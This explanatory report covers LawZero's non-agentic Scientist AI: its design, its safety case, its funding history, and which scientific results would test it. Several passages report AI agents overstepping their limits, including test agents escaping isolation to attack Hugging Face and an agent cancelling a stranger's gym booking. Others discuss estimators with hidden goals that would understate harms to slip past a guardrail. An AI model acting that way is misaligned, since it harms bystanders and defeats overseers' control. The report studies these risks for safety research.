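# Can narrow scientific results win money, researchers and government support for non-agentic AI?

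## What is non-agentic AI, and why would its builders want scientific results?

Non-agentic AI predicts or explains things but has no goals of its own and little power to act. An AI agent chooses and takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. The leading AI companies now concentrate on agents. Some researchers think this is dangerous and want a powerful alternative. The best-known attempt is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed and are now developing at LawZero, a research non-profit in Montreal.

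A project of this kind needs money, researchers and compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It may also need governments to favour cautious designs. Its builders could seek this support by first producing a narrow scientific result of a kind outsiders already value. Such a result is a measured advance in one field, such as protein structure or weather, from a model built for that field. The risk is that people would welcome it as ordinary AI for science. That label covers the use of AI to speed up research and the programmes and companies that fund it, whatever their view of AI risk.

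### One research task, done two ways

Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for a lung disease. An agent given this goal would search the literature, write code to screen molecules, order tests, read the results and revise its plan. It might work for days, with a person checking on it occasionally. Its developers would probably have trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes and so makes the behaviour that produced them more frequent.

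*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same research could proceed without an agent. The system starts from existing data and assigns probabilities to several theories of the disease. It then suggests experiments, favouring those with a high information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories. People run the experiments and add the observations to the data, and the cycle starts again.

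An experiment's information gain depends on how much competing theories disagree about its outcome. Suppose two theories are equally probable. If both predict that a compound will work, testing it cannot tell them apart, and the gain is zero. If one theory gives the compound a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%, the test yields on average about 0.53 bits of the one bit needed to determine which is right. Nobody can do this calculation for every conceivable experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate information gain from many simulated trials. For each trial, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory, then an outcome that the theory would predict. The trained network is then used to train another to suggest experiments.

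Both methods might arrive at the same drug, but they differ in who acts on the world and in what the training rewarded. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, like a chess engine's preference for winning. They argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger, and Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence while reducing the other two.

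A non-agentic model can easily become part of an agent, so "non-agentic" describes a model together with the way people use it. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, anyone could ask a pure predictor which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, feed back what happened and ask again. The predictor and the loop together make an agent. A laboratory that passed the model's suggested experiments straight to a robot, with no person in the cycle, would be a good part of the way to building one.

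The case for accepting these restrictions rests on how companies train current AI systems. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and human writers have goals, including self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of. Bengio's group fears that these two steps together produce goals that nobody specified. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, collect recent incidents relevant to this fear. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later investigations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. In a less serious case, an Australian asked an agent whether it could move him up a gym-class waiting list, and it cancelled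 the booking of the person at the front. Such incidents are good evidence that agents take unauthorized routes to their goals. Builders of non-agentic AI would still want scientific results, because the incidents don't show that a system without agency could do enough useful work to compete with agents.

### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Scientist AI has two main parts. A generator proposes hypotheses, causal explanations and arguments, and a neutral estimator assigns them probabilities. If a user asks whether a drug will treat a lung disease, the generator might suggest that the drug blocks a particular inflammatory signal. The estimator would then judge how probable that mechanism is, and how probable a cure is if the mechanism is real. The system can average over several such explanations and show them to the user with the final probability. Only the estimator has to be neutral.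 Fornasiere and colleagues write that the generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, so long as the estimator checks them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful prover it doesn't need to trust.

The training data separate facts from statements about facts. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though his claim is false. The estimator treats the truth of each claim as a separate unknown and estimates it from all the evidence. If the internet filled up with pages declaring the Earth flat, the estimator should infer a lot about the people who write such pages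 but barely change its estimate of the Earth's shape. Published scientific theories are also treated as claims, which leaves room for rivals to the current consensus. LawZero calls this procedure contextualization. Its safety purpose is to let the system explain human goals and persuasion without copying them.

The other unusual feature is that the estimator gets no feedback during training about the downstream effects of its predictions. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. The estimator learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers are not allowed to choose between versions of it based on what happened after release. If they later observe the effects of a prediction, they can use those observations only as data for a future training run. The estimator can still forecast what an action would cause, but its training doesn't reward it for causing anything.

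Some forecasts change what they forecast, as when a published price prediction moves the market. A system that accounted for this might learn to choose answers that come true because it gave them. LawZero's remedy is to ask hypothetical questions, such as how probable an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypotheticals accurately is an open problem.

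### Three intended uses

The 2025 paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI. It would help human scientists speed up research, notably in healthcare. It would also serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and can block that action. Finally, it would help researchers build more capable AI with less danger. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) widened this third use to understanding the risks of AI and how to avoid them.

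Lu and Bengio illustrate the guardrail with an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The estimator gives how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and separate code compares those probabilities with limits people set in advance. Used this way, non-agentic AI makes agents safer to deploy rather than replacing them.

Science comes first in the paper's list of uses, but LawZero's researchers planned to begin with the guardrail, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Scientific work could still start modestly, according to the 2025 paper, because most investigations stay within one domain. Models specialized in that domain might be enough for now, and a larger non-agentic system could later pass on some of its general ability to them. Bengio and colleagues cite existing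 systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, to show that discovery does not require agents. The example supports their point, but it also shows that a laboratory can build an excellent scientific predictor without adopting Scientist AI.

### The safety case of summer 2026

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses one danger: that training might accidentally produce an estimator with hidden goals, which would understate harms so that its own guardrail let them through.

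They start by observing that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, the estimator might have to misjudge 100 critical moments in each user's conversations, always in the dangerous direction, to do severe damage to 100 users. If one estimator in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. This figure only gives a sense of scale, since real errors need not be independent and the theorem does not assume that they are.

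The theorem itself is short:

probability of a dangerous estimator ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose randomly initialized estimators are grouped, before any training, by how far their answers depart from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous estimator would be at most one in a million. Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small *C*. If the effects of predictions never influence training, then training does not directly favor the rare estimators whose predictions do harm.

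Given those two quantities, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The result depends on whether both are small. The paper gives reasons to think so but no measurements, and acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous estimators in a deliberate search would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none could not confirm it.

The case also requires that the data and the system's starting assumptions favour no particular outcome, and that even a perfectly honest estimator, deployed behind its guardrail, keep the total added risk below the chosen limit. A companion argument about accuracy assumes that with enough data and compute the estimator approaches the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the evidence by the rules of probability. The estimator would then also be well calibrated with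 respect to those probabilities, meaning it would rarely be confident where the evidence does not justify confidence. The paper does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by thin data, or the safety of agents built on top of the estimator. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, likewise presents it as a formal case that depends on assumptions.

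The paper leaves empirical tests to future work and specifies contextualization as a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. A successful scientific model built to this design would therefore supply missing evidence that the method can produce accurate predictions in at least one field. It would be weaker evidence for the argument about hidden goals, because a model that knows only proteins or weather has few chances to attempt the long, coordinated deceptions that the theorem addresses.

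### From a scientific result to a safety programme

Bengio launched LawZero on June 3, 2025, with more than 15 researchers and philanthropic backing. It began inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, which remains its operating partner. According to its launch statement, LawZero is a non-profit so that it is insulated from market and government pressures. But a non-profit has no shares to sell, so LawZero cannot raise capital the way AI companies usually do. It still wants to grow quickly, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, and now describes itself on its website as a "global AI safety nonprofit startup".

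Scientific results could help such an organization most directly by suggesting that its approach has a low safety tax, which is safety researchers' term for what developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the higher this tax is, the stronger the incentive for developers to go ahead without the safety measures. The tax looks high for Scientist AI. LawZero would train the long-term version from scratch by an unfamiliar method, and Dung and Mai judge that only substantial empirical research can show whether it fits with the standard way of building models. A strong result in a field with agreed measures of success would suggest that the tax is low at least in that field. A donor or a minister could also assess such a result more easily than a theorem about the rarity of dangerous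 estimators.

Companies and countries are racing to build agents because they expect great benefits from them. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also suggest that governments might find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous systems if people could get many of those benefits more safely. A cure or a better forecast from a non-agentic model would be an example of such a benefit.

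As a strategy for winning support, this reasoning forms a chain of four links:

1. **Achievement.** A non-agentic system produces a result that specialists recognize as an advance.
2. **Credit.** People attribute the result to the non-agentic design.
3. **Resources.** The result brings in money, researchers, compute or government support.
4. **Direction.** Those resources go to the safety programme.

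The strategy works only if every step succeeds, so it can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not to succeed. For illustration, if each of four steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole strategy would have about a 24% chance.

Achievement fails if the model does no better than the tools scientists already have. Credit fails if observers attribute the success to good data, ample compute or a talented team, as they easily might in a field where ordinary predictors already do well. Resources fail to arrive if people admire and cite the result but no budget, career or law changes. Direction can fail even when there is plenty of money. A restricted grant, which the recipient may spend only on the purpose the funder names, could pay for ten years of drug discovery but no work on guardrails.

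Failures of credit and direction lead to absorption, in which others use and fund a safety-motivated result as ordinary AI for science and drop its safety purpose. Absorption is hard to notice from outside because the laboratory may still be growing, publishing and winning prizes. Support can also come without a scientific result. LawZero's first donors gave during its incubation, when Scientist AI was still a research plan.

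## What has paid for LawZero so far?

LawZero started with about US$30 million from private donors in June 2025. The Gates Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA contributed next, and Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September 2026. The reasons given in the announcements and news reports described below are the dangers of AI agents, two governments' wish to depend less on foreign technology, and discoveries that Scientist AI might one day help people make. None of these sources cites a scientific advance by a LawZero model.

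### The first US$35 million

In the spring of 2024, Bengio began the work that became LawZero, according to The Logic. When he announced it in June 2025, he had about US$30 million in donations. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) names two of the donors: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (Zeff, 2025) adds the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the risks of powerful technologies. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute had funded work on AI risk for years, so Bengio did not have to persuade them that the problem was real.

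LawZero's public case at launch was mostly about safety. Bengio pointed to worrying behaviour in two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. He also presented LawZero as an alternative to laboratories with commercial interests. The donors may have had other reasons for giving. They could read a research plan but had no working Scientist AI to test, so they probably relied a good deal on their opinion of Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his contributions to AI.

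LawZero gave science more prominence when it announced its next grant, from the Gates Foundation, on August 25, 2025. The headline was about safe systems "That Can Improve Scientific Discovery" (LawZero, 2025), but the grant was for AI safety benchmarks (standard tests) and algorithms. LawZero wrote that Scientist AI would make new guardrails possible and "would be helpful in a variety of fields including scientific research and drug discovery". Bengio spoke of propelling scientific discovery, and Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president and executive director, spoke of systems capable of improving research. These statements were all about the future, and LawZero did not mention a drug candidate, an experiment or a comparison with existing scientific tools.

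The emphasis suited the Gates Foundation, whose chief executive, Mark Suzman, has said that it will use AI to help reduce poverty and improve health (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant but said it had now raised more than US$35 million in all. Compared with its earlier total, that suggests a grant of around US$5 million, though both totals are rounded and other gifts could have arrived over the summer.

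This grant is the best evidence in LawZero's history that a scientific benefit can help win support, though the benefit was only promised. It was also the reverse of absorption, because the prospect of better science accompanied a grant for safety research. The promise could still become a burden if a foundation that cares about health eventually asks what Scientist AI has done for medicine, which LawZero could not answer with a good set of safety benchmarks.

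### Two governments take an interest

Government support began with a mention in a declaration of intent on AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed it at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2026. The agreement is mainly about secure computing infrastructure, research, commercialization and skills, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The alliance is meant to help the two countries and other trusted partners reduce their dependence on foreign technology. "Sovereign" here refers to a country's ability to run important AI systems without needing permission from companies or governments elsewhere.

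LawZero was a small part of this. The ministers discussed working with organizations that develop "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems that are safe because of how they are built, not because of restrictions added afterwards. They named LawZero as an example, and the declaration lists such work as a potential area for cooperation. The Canadian government described LawZero as the creation of a Turing Award winner but announced no money for it.

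Five days later Solomon went further, saying in a speech at a side event to an international AI summit in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, reports that LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total. The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a news summary, cites an unnamed source for a figure of more than $100 million. This is weak evidence, but the later commitment makes the figure believable.

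Solomon gave two reasons in New Delhi: safety research had to develop alongside AI's capabilities, and Canada needed its own infrastructure to support that research. The first is a reason to fund LawZero in particular, but the second could justify a data centre for almost any Canadian AI project.

### Bengio's case to the Senate

Bengio connected the two reasons in testimony to a Senate committee on March 12, 2026. His testimony, in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), starts with the concentration of advanced AI in a few American and Chinese companies. He suggested that in a few years perhaps half of Canada's economy would run on AI. If the systems came from abroad, another government could use export controls to cut off access overnight. He compared this to an economy that runs on oil from only two countries, which could then demand whatever they liked. Canada also had a problem with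 data, because the US government could obtain information held by American companies even in data centres in Canada.

His remedy was to build safe, advanced AI in Canada. The country probably could not afford this alone, so he recommended working with "like-minded" countries, and named most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand as candidates. When a senator asked whether he meant new laws, he said he was talking more about investment in research and development, shared among countries with talent, compute, capital and energy. He also wanted regulation and treaties.

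LawZero's part in this plan was to develop methods that the leading companies neglect because they are racing each other. Bengio also argued for funding such an organization alongside universities. He said academic researchers are good at open science, but a country that builds dangerous models needs some institutions that can choose not to publish everything. LawZero could release its work or keep it closed, depending on the risk.

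Asked about LawZero's mandate, he described AI without a hidden agenda that would follow human instructions, including instructions to avoid harming vulnerable people. He did not mention drug discovery or faster science in that answer. His five-minute opening statement to the committee, which covers science and technology, would have been a natural opportunity to present a scientific result, but he spoke about danger, power and international cooperation.

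The testimony cannot have led to the letter of intent, which came first. But Bengio told the senators that he had been recommending partnerships of this kind for months and had visited many of the countries concerned to talk to officials. Canada and Germany later adopted much the same arrangement, so his argument may well have influenced them. Only the safety half of that argument favours non-agentic AI, though, because a country that fears losing access to American models could protect itself just as well with a home-grown agent, provided the agent worked.

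Canadian policy already shows both purposes. At the Government of Canada's June launch of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon gave a safety reason when he described LawZero as building a new generation of AI to oversee the agents that leading laboratories deploy. But he mentioned LawZero together with Cohere, a Toronto company that already sells AI products and was valued at US$6.8 billion, according to The Logic. In mid-July, Ramadori was still seeking federal money and would not discuss specifics.

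### Donated compute and the C$300 million commitment

On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, whose chips most large AI developers use. LawZero published its formal safety case the same month. It said it needed such resources to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI at scale. Ramadori thanked NVIDIA for helping to advance "the fundamental science behind the Scientist AI", by which he meant research on the system itself. The release cites no discovery made with the system. LawZero gave neither the size nor the value of the donation, and NVIDIA gave no reasons for it in the release. NVIDIA might have wanted to support safety, gain goodwill or see another laboratory build on its hardware, but the donation alone doesn't show which.

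The largest commitment came on September 16 at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. LawZero (2026) announced "up to" C$300 million from Canada and Germany together. The governments could pay less than that, though some headlines left out "up to". The full sum would be much larger than anything LawZero had raised before. At about 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, it would be about US$210 million, six times the total that LawZero reported in August 2025.

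LawZero will use the money to expand its research team and obtain large-scale compute. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Even if Scientist AI never beats a standard model at anything, Canada will have paid for computing capacity at home and Germany will have attracted a research office. This makes the commitment easier to defend politically, but weaker evidence that the non-agentic design persuaded the two governments.

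Solomon gave the familiar reasons, saying that investing in "homegrown innovation like Scientist AI" would strengthen Canada's sovereign capacity and help ensure that people build the next generation of AI safely and "on Canadian terms". LawZero (2026) put more emphasis on danger, citing recent incidents as evidence that the rapid acceleration of AI brings serious risks. OpenAI had reported the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and in the weeks before the announcement several researchers from large AI companies had warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone, as Riehl notes.

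Scientific discovery had a minor place in September. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) lists it after the guardrail among the eventual uses LawZero hopes for, the same order as in LawZero's product plans.

### Guardrails first

LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that other companies could attach to their existing models to restrain those models' worst tendencies. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told The Logic that it could then take several routes. It might work with companies such as Cohere to build its core method into their systems, or produce an entirely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. She did not list a product for biologists or weather forecasters.

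There may be a market for such a tool. The Logic cites a forecast by the market research firm Precedence Research that worldwide sales of products for AI trust, risk and security will grow by nearly 500%, to US$21 billion in 2035. Such forecasts are often wrong, and the category covers far more than guardrails, but companies have a practical reason to buy. Major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses that AI causes, so a business that uses agents may have to bear those losses itself. Another reason, which Bengio gave the senators, is that AI systems work too fast and at too large a scale for people to check every action.

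Ramadori says that sales are secondary. He told The Logic that if rival models became so safe that LawZero's product was only 10% better and nobody bought it, his staff would still open champagne. This fits LawZero's non-profit status, but it leaves the organization dependent on people who will pay for safety without expecting a profit. The September commitment made two governments its largest known source of support, although it aims to stay insulated from government pressure.

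The plan is also why LawZero needs so much compute. A guardrail has to assess an agent's proposals as they arrive, and Scientist AI is supposed to weigh several explanations before giving a probability. Training a new general model would add a much larger cost. Ramadori said in July that he wanted federal support partly to cover these needs. This matched Solomon's stated wish for Canadian infrastructure.

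A model for a single scientific field would usually require much less money. LawZero could have tried to produce a narrow scientific result with its early donations, then used that result to seek larger sums. Instead, it prepared a guardrail and a theoretical argument, and still obtained the larger commitment. The choice is understandable, because a buyer of guardrails wants to know how often the product blocks harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones, and could not learn either from success with proteins.

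### The stated reasons compared

The table sorts the publicly stated reasons for each commitment, combining the funders' statements with LawZero's. The last column shows how prominently Bengio's reputation featured in them.

| Support | Safety | Sovereignty | Scientific benefit | Bengio's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private donors, June 2025: about US$30 million | Main reason | None given | One intended use | Prominent in news coverage |
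| Gates Foundation, August 2025: sum undisclosed | Purpose of the grant | None given | Promised, including drug discovery | Cited by LawZero |
| Canada–Germany declaration, February 2026: no money for LawZero | Safe-by-design AI | Main reason | None given | Cited by Ottawa |
| Ottawa's letter of intent, February 2026: no official sum | Main reason | Canadian infrastructure | None given | Noted in news coverage |
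| NVIDIA, July 2026: compute of undisclosed value | Safe-by-design AI | None given | None given | Not mentioned |
| Canada and Germany, September 2026: up to C$300 million | Main reason | Main reason | A later hope | Noted in news coverage |

Safety appears in every row, so it is the most consistent reason for funding. Sovereignty appears only when governments are involved, and governments offered by far the most money. Scientific benefit was prominent once, for a funder with a health mission. Because that was a single grant of unknown size, it is weak evidence of what other health funders would pay, and it doesn't show that scientific promises bring in only a few million dollars.

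Trust in the founder is the hardest reason to assess. No funder said outright that it gave because of Bengio, but descriptions of LawZero regularly begin with his prizes and citations, and Solomon has appeared beside him at public events. Bengio earned that reputation in mainstream AI research, so in one sense scientific success did help pay for LawZero. But that earlier work gave no evidence that a non-agentic system could do useful work. Another group with the same design and an unknown leader might need a result of its own much sooner.

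Public reasons are also only a partial guide to private ones. A minister announcing a grant chooses arguments that voters will accept, and a non-profit thanking a donor chooses arguments that the donor will like. LawZero evidently adapts its case to its audience, as fundraisers ordinarily do. The Gates announcement has discovery in its headline, while Bengio's testimony about the same research programme dwells on national independence. The prominence of a reason may therefore depend on the audience.

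### Would a scientific result have brought more?

LawZero's history shows that a non-agentic project can attract large sums before it produces a scientific result. Private donors committed tens of millions of US dollars to a plan. Two governments then offered hundreds of millions of Canadian dollars, although LawZero had reported no result in a scientific field in the meantime.

A scientific result might still have helped LawZero's fundraising. LawZero received every commitment without one, so there is no case with a result for comparison. With a successful drug model, it might have secured the money earlier, attracted health ministries or obtained a firm sum instead of a ceiling. It might equally have received the same amount. A fair comparison would need a similar organization that did have a result, and few resemble LawZero in both aims and founder.

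Ottawa signed its letter of intent months before the safety case appeared, so that paper cannot have prompted Ottawa's first promise of support. It could have helped turn the promise into a specific commitment by September, but so could the summer's incidents, the negotiations with Germany or the wish for something to announce at ALL IN. Canada had said in February that Germany would be the conference's Country of the Year.

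Funders who back a new laboratory know they are paying for a possibility. When the funding comes up for renewal, after several years and perhaps C$300 million, they can ask what the laboratory has built, and a new minister may feel no loyalty to a predecessor's project. LawZero could answer with a guardrail that companies use, which would be closer to its purpose than a scientific result. But the guardrail might take longer than expected, or ordinary safety tools might improve enough to make it unremarkable. In either case, a scientific result would give LawZero something concrete to show. The September commitment gives LawZero time to decide whether to pursue one, and reduces the pressure to take whatever scientific project a funder wants.

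## Which scientific results would be evidence for a non-agentic design?

A scientific result could support three claims about non-agentic AI. The easiest to show is that prediction without agency is useful. It is harder to show that one non-agentic training method works across many fields, and harder still to show that a general non-agentic system can rival agents.

LawZero's plans depend most on non-agentic AI rivalling agents in ability. Companies are unlikely to give up agents for a system that can do only a small part of the same work. Bengio and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. By contrast, few scientists doubt that prediction is useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes predictive models trained on scientific data as several decades old and now commonplace. AlphaFold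 and GenCast are two of the most successful.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Google DeepMind's paper on the second version, says that earlier predictions fell far short of experimental accuracy.

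Protein structure prediction already had a respected test, a competition called CASP that researchers have run every two years since 1994. Teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes CASP as doubly blind, because the teams do not know the answers and the assessors do not know whose predictions they are marking. Lupas and several co-authors helped assess the 2020 round, which AlphaFold2 entered.

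AlphaFold2 scored about 0.88 on 96 proteins, where 1 means the predicted backbone closely matches the measured one. According to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, this corresponds to an error of about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. The baseline was the 145 other entries in the CASP competition, which ranks teams by z-scores. A z-score measures how far a prediction is above or below the average. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold2 a summed z-score of 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up.

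DeepMind has since replaced AlphaFold2. The latest version also predicts how drugs bind to proteins, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

### GenCast

Weather forecasters usually run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If rain falls in 30 of 50 runs, they can put the chance of rain at about 60%. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, uses machine learning to produce such a set of forecasts. Its developers trained it on decades of reanalysis data, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physical model. In eight minutes, it forecasts more than 80 variables worldwide for 15 days, in 12-hour steps.

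*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Alet and colleagues, 2023) compares a weather model of the same name with ENS, the forecast system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which the paper calls the best operational system of its kind. In a retrospective test, GenCast was more skilful than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. The developers checked GenCast's forecasts against ERA5, a reanalysis of past weather, and ENS's forecasts against the European Centre's own estimates of current conditions. This gives each system the record closest to its own data, but it makes the comparison less simple than CASP's.

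By June 2025, GenCast was already the baseline in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced a newer model called FGN. A laboratory that begins a weather project today must therefore beat GenCast's successors, and a win over ENS would no longer attract the same attention.

### Why neither model tests Scientist AI

Both models are good evidence that prediction without agency can be useful, but they provide little evidence about Scientist AI because their developers used methods specific to each problem. AlphaFold depends heavily on comparisons between related proteins, which have no equivalent in weather data. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, so these comparisons contain clues to the protein's shape.

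Neither model has the main parts of Scientist AI. They do not generate explanations in ordinary language or estimate the probability of whatever statement a user writes. Their training data consist mostly of measurements and simulations, so training them did not require working out whether a source was lying or mistaken, which is the problem contextualization is meant to solve.

Their developers also trained them on fixed datasets without rewarding them for the effects of their forecasts. This is normal for scientific predictors and is already close to LawZero's consequence invariance. The two successes therefore cannot show whether LawZero's additional requirements help or harm a model.

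IFP attributes models like AlphaFold to large, well-organized datasets, experts who understand both AI and the scientific field, and compute. AlphaFold's developers, for example, could use the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of measured protein structures that dates from 1971. The same factors could explain the success of a LawZero model built with similar resources, whether or not its non-agentic design helped.

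### Four tests of increasing strength

A scientific success by just any specialized model is the weakest evidence for a non-agentic design. Many specialized models already make useful predictions, and anyone who accepts this will learn almost nothing about non-agentic AI in general from one more example.

A win by LawZero's own method would be more informative, provided that LawZero included a control, such as a model given standard training on the same data with the same compute. Any consistent difference between the two models would then be hard to attribute to the data or the compute.

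LawZero could test a prediction from the 2025 paper, in which Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI should need much less real data than a model that learns answers directly. Scientist AI would first learn how the world works, then use that knowledge to generate practice questions for the part that gives answers. They compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code although playing well takes a large neural network. If LawZero's model matched the control with a tenth of the real data, that would support this argument specifically. The researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the underlying methods, which include GFlowNets, had been tried only on small theories within single domains.

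Comparing a non-agentic system with agents at equal compute would test whether it can rival them. The organizers would need to count the compute used for both training and answering questions. They would also need to count human work, because people run the experiments that a non-agentic system suggests. The agents should be allowed to use specialized models as tools. IFP points out that the most sophisticated platforms for automated research already use such models, so a fair opponent in biology would be an agent with access to AlphaFold.

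Repetition across fields is the most demanding test. LawZero would name the fields in advance and use the same method in each, with no major redesign. DeepMind's record does not meet this standard, even though it covers proteins and weather. IFP notes that AlphaFold, GenCast and the DNA model Evo2 each have a new architecture designed for their field.

LawZero could afford some of these tests. IFP estimates that GenCast's training run cost about $10,000, and that Evo2's final run would have cost about $10 million if NVIDIA had not donated the hardware. These figures exclude staff, failed attempts and creating the data. A lack of data may be a bigger obstacle than money, because developers have already worked in most of the fields that have good datasets.

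Repeated success would still not guarantee that the system works on new problems. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up answers in a huge table. It passes 120 tests, but without a theory of how the table was made, nobody can say whether it will pass the next one. Worden concludes that tests alone can never justify confidence in a neural network. That is too strong for ordinary prediction, where a long record of forecasting similar weather justifies some trust. But the argument is a serious objection to treating success with proteins or weather as evidence about a general system, whose future problems would differ greatly from its tests.

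### Calibration in practice

LawZero claims that its method should produce well-calibrated probabilities, so calibration is an obvious thing to measure. Suppose a model gives each of 100 compounds a 95% chance of blocking a certain protein. The model is well calibrated for predictions of this kind if about 95 of them do, and overconfident if only 60 do.

The error matters when a laboratory decides what to test next, because a yes-or-no experiment gives the most information when its outcome is most uncertain. Testing a compound yields 0.29 bits on average if it has a 95% chance of working, and 0.97 bits if it has a 60% chance. A laboratory that trusted the overconfident model's 95% when the chance was really 60% would skip the test as nearly pointless, although it would provide more than three times as much information as the laboratory expected.

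A convincing result would have to show that the model is calibrated and that it gives higher probabilities to the compounds that work than to those that don't. If 60 of the 100 compounds work, a model that assigns each one a 60% probability is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a chemist choose between them.

Scientist AI should have an advantage here because it averages over competing explanations. If one explanation predicts that a compound will work and an equally good one predicts that it will fail, the system should give a probability near 50%. A model trained in the standard way can settle on either explanation and give a confident answer. The advantage is still only a prediction, and GenCast already produces useful probabilities by other means.

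*SciPredict*, a test from the company Scale AI, shows how researchers could measure this across the natural sciences. It describes the set-up of experiments published after March 2025 to a model and asks it to predict the outcomes. Human experts who took the test knew fairly well when to trust their own predictions, as their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they judged the outcomes more predictable. The paper concludes that AI needs this awareness as well as better predictions. Such a test would suit Scientist AI because it requires judgement about experiments but not the ability to carry them out.

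### How much should a funder's opinion change?

Consider a funder who gives a 10% chance to the claim that a general non-agentic system can rival agents. A new result should change this figure only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The funder can calculate the change with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

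Suppose the claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and LawZero announces an excellent protein model. A capable team with good data might have an 80% chance of producing one even if the claim is false, and an 88% chance if it is true. The result is 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 1.1 to 9, or about 11%.

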